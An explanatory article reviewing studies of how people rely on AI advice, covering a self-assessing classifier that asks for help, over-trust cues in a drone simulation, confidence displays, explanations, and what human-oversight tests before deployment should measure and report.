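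People often have low sensitivity to whether AI advice is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own answer 34% of the time, and wrong advice that contradicted their correct answer 20% of the time. Those rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 towards rejecting advice, which means people tend to keep an answer they have already chosen.

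### A classifier that asks for help

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested whether people judge a system better when it has a better estimate of its own competence. Their system has three parts:

1. A probe estimates whether an image classifier's label is right.
2. A trust model predicts how much the person currently trusts the classifier. Its inputs are the classifier's accuracy and confidence, and whether the person has gone along with its requests for help.
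3. A decision rule determines whether to ask the person for help with the next image.

Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also work, took part in two rounds of eight. Each person sorted 50 photographs of animals and vehicles with an "Aware" classifier and 50 with an "Unaware" one. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, but the Aware one took its confidence from the probe, while the Unaware one used the ordinary softmax percentage.

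Participants saw each photograph with a message that the classifier did or did not need assistance. They had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type a label themselves. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier so far. The team scored 100 points for each photograph, or zero if the participant took over needlessly or left an error uncorrected.

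In the first round, the classifier issued a request for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell by five points when a participant ignored a request and rose by five when they took over without one. The trust model was not yet in use. The table gives the round's average results. Its last four rows are calculated from the first two, using 40 correct and 10 incorrect labels per session.

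| | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Under-reliance rate | 23% | 10% |
| Over-reliance rate | 48% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Bias (c) | −0.33 | −0.28 |

Participants' sensitivity more than doubled while their bias hardly changed, so they became better at choosing when to step in, not just more cautious. They also reported about 34% more trust in the Aware classifier, although it was no more accurate.

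For the second round, the researchers trained the trust model on data from the first round. They replaced the threshold with a network that used predicted trust and the classifier's confidence to estimate whether the participant would help. The trust predictions were typically accurate to within about two points on a 100-point scale. Trust in the Aware classifier was about 52% higher than in the Unaware one, and reliance and team accuracy again improved significantly.

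These results are evidence for better self-assessment, but not for trust prediction. Both classifiers used the trust model in the second round, so comparing them cannot show whether the model helped. The model also received information about whether the classifier had been right, which a machine in ordinary use would rarely have. The photographs were clear enough for participants to label nearly all of them, yet participants left about a quarter of the Aware classifier's errors uncorrected.

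Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that the participants were experienced with AI, and that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment in unfamiliar situations. They have applied for a patent on the technology.

### A warning based on behaviour

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes an earlier method, which infers over-trust when someone keeps choosing automation for a task that they would do better themselves. The system then gives them a cue to reconsider. This method does not need a self-assessment for each image.

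In an online experiment, participants flew a simulated drone over roads and chose between automatic and manual inspection for potholes. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell from 90% to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop throughout. The system gave a cue if a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at either of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue.

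Without a cue, participants chose manual inspection 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. With the written message, the share rose from 17% to 63%, and with the other cues it rose to between 37% and 42%. The permanent indicator had shown the same problem, but only the message referred to the participant's choice. Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the message and 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

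Time pressure may explain some of the reliance. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would take 550 seconds, 40 more than the time limit. The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 people who started, because the others strayed off course and ran out of time.

The cue signals when people should stop relying on the drone in general, while Warmsley and colleagues' system requests help with particular images. The cue works only if the system can detect that its accuracy has fallen below the person's. Okamura and Yamada knew when this had happened because they controlled the weather in their experiment. Tesla's visibility alerts require a similar assessment on a real road.

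### Displayed confidence

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, asked 74 people to accept or replace a classifier's labels for 160 photographs. Half of the labels were wrong. Each participant used four screens, one without confidence information and three that showed it as a colour code, a percentage or a bar graph of the five most likely labels. Ninety-three per cent preferred a screen with confidence information, but none of these screens significantly raised trust or helped people tell right labels from wrong ones.

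Being able to see the object clearly mattered far more. The researchers had cropped and blurred half of the photographs. On the clear ones, participants accepted 87% of right labels and 7% of wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 2.6. On the blurred ones, they accepted 60% of right labels and 31% of wrong ones, and sensitivity fell to about 0.7. People therefore caught fewer errors when they could see less and needed more help, as might happen to a driver in fog.

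Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the displays failed because they used softmax percentages. Their own results fit that explanation, but they gave participants a plain request for help as well as a better number, so the request may also have contributed. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the aids that had no effect on appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed.

### Highlighted regions and other explanations

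Some studies evaluate highlighted image regions by asking people for their opinions of the highlights. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether the highlights gave enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether they trusted that decision. Such ratings cannot show whether the students would have noticed a wrong decision.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured confidence and accuracy separately. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Participants first answered alone. They could change their answer after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

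| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

In a second experiment with 100 students, the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between the types of help were not statistically significant. Correcting an error required finding the right panel among eight, so some students may have spotted errors that they could not fix.

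Explanations worked much better with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
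| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations made students more willing to accept right answers and better at correcting wrong ones. Only this group beat the AI's accuracy of 60%.

The puzzles and the logic questions differed in several ways. A reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions. The probabilities may have helped less with logic because the model often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Cohen and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

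An explanation of a perception system's output probably helps when it directs people to evidence they can check. For example, if the software highlights a supposed crack, an inspector can examine that spot, but there is no highlight on a crack the software missed.

In Berger and colleagues' wider comparison, sensitivity also showed no clear pattern of improvement across the 16 experimental conditions with explanations.

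Explanations can also change how predictable a system feels without making people better at predicting it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They showed 200 people 20 outputs from software that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences.

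Highlighting influential words made the system feel more predictable than showing the same information as bar charts, but people's predictions were no more accurate. Adding randomness to the software made their predictions worse but did not make the system feel less predictable. With other factors held constant, people who felt better able to predict the system predicted it somewhat more accurately, while those who trusted it more did worse. A person can also predict the system's label correctly without realising that the label is wrong, so safety testers would need to ask about errors directly.

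### Past failures and practice

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) describes a way to tell people about failures before they use a robot. In its example, a robot estimates that it can pour corn successfully eight times in ten and might spill some on the floor. Participants also learn that it succeeded in three of five attempts to pour milk and failed by knocking over the carton.

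A user can learn what to watch for from the description of the failure. The success rate is much less informative, because three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The user also has to judge whether pouring corn is similar enough to pouring milk for the results to apply.

Telling people about a system's limits can change how they behave. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment with automated vehicles in which telling people about a vehicle's capabilities and limitations raised their trust and reduced accidents with the less capable vehicle. Seeing a system fail may not be enough to change behaviour. People followed the evacuation robot after watching it fail, perhaps because nobody had told them what the failure meant for its directions in a fire.

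Practice helps only if people find out which outputs were wrong. Warmsley and colleagues' participants saw the classifier's label after every decision and could compare it with a clear photograph. Okamura and Yamada withheld the correct answers because a real drone operator would not have them. Blind participants in Hong and Kacorri's study caught no more errors in their second round than in their first. None of these studies compared practice with and without feedback, so they cannot show how much feedback helps.

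A training session also needs to include enough errors for trainees to learn from. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a trainee who sees 200 real outputs will probably see no errors. Trainers could add recorded failures, but they should mix in successes, because Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the factors that made reliance less appropriate.

### Keeping the person's answer separate

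Designers can collect a human judgement before anyone sees a system's output, instead of helping people judge that output. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions, and measures that make people think before accepting advice, among the more successful methods. Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version by recombining decisions from their 10 datasets. In this version, one person and the AI answer independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

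In every dataset, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, because the second person often sided with the AI and outvoted a first person who had been right.

A voting rule that raises average accuracy could therefore let more of the machine's errors through. Following up every disagreement, as engineers can with welds, would be safer, but in a moving car there is no time to vote or to follow up.

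### From the laboratory to the field

None of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed reported a field study, and few involved expert participants. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Professional skill may help people catch errors, but explanations do not always help professionals catch them. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer no more accurately when advice came with an explanation than when it did not.

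The classifiers and puzzle-solving models in these experiments were also wrong 20% to 50% of the time, far more often than a safety-critical system should be. Suppose the inspectors in group B move to software that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, but they reject right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. In 100,000 outputs, they would reject 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones. Fewer than 2% of their rejections would be justified, and their employer would probably ask them to reject fewer outputs.

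If people remain equally able to recognise errors, with a sensitivity of 2.5, but need so much more evidence before they object that they reject only one right output in 1,000, they will accept about 73% of wrong outputs instead of 20%. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore make people look much more vigilant than they would be at work, where errors are rarer.

The low stakes may bias results in the other direction. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. A student who earns a few shekels for solving a puzzle correctly may put in less effort than a nurse responsible for a patient.

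People probably become worse at noticing errors the longer they use a system. Participants in a short experiment have little to do except judge the system, while the drivers in Reagan and colleagues' trial paid less attention after a month. The laboratory results are good evidence that trust ratings, confidence and preference can all rise without better judgement, but they are a poor guide to how many errors a particular group of users will catch.

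### What a test before deployment should report

EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. An opinion article, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argues that developers should test each high-risk system to find out whether people use its good advice and reject its bad advice. Such a test would need to report at least the following:

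- **The users.** Who took part, how much training they had, and how they compare with the people who will use the system. Results from engineers would tell a care home little about its night staff.
- **The errors.** How many there were, of what kinds and in which conditions. They should include missed detections and errors made with high confidence, since neither will trigger a warning.
- **The four outcomes.** How many right and wrong outputs users accepted and rejected in each condition, with sensitivity, bias and the uncertainty in each figure.
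- **The comparisons.** How the person and the system each perform alone, and how people respond to a sham aid, such as He and colleagues' random confidence number.
- **The timing.** How long users took to correct an error, and how long they would have in practice.
- **The effect of experience.** Results from the first day and after weeks of normal use, with errors about as rare as they will be in service.

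To show with 95% confidence that users accept fewer than 10% of wrong outputs, a test needs at least 29 independent errors, and with only 29, users must catch all of them. If the system makes one error per 1,000 outputs, the test would need about 29,000 outputs. Developers could speed this up by adding known errors, using recordings or a simulator wherever a missed error could hurt someone. But if they add too many, users will become more alert than they would be at work.

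The safety case can then use the measured over-reliance rate. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and inspectors accept 73% of its errors, about one error gets through per 1,370 outputs. A developer who used the 20% from the original test would have claimed one in 5,000.
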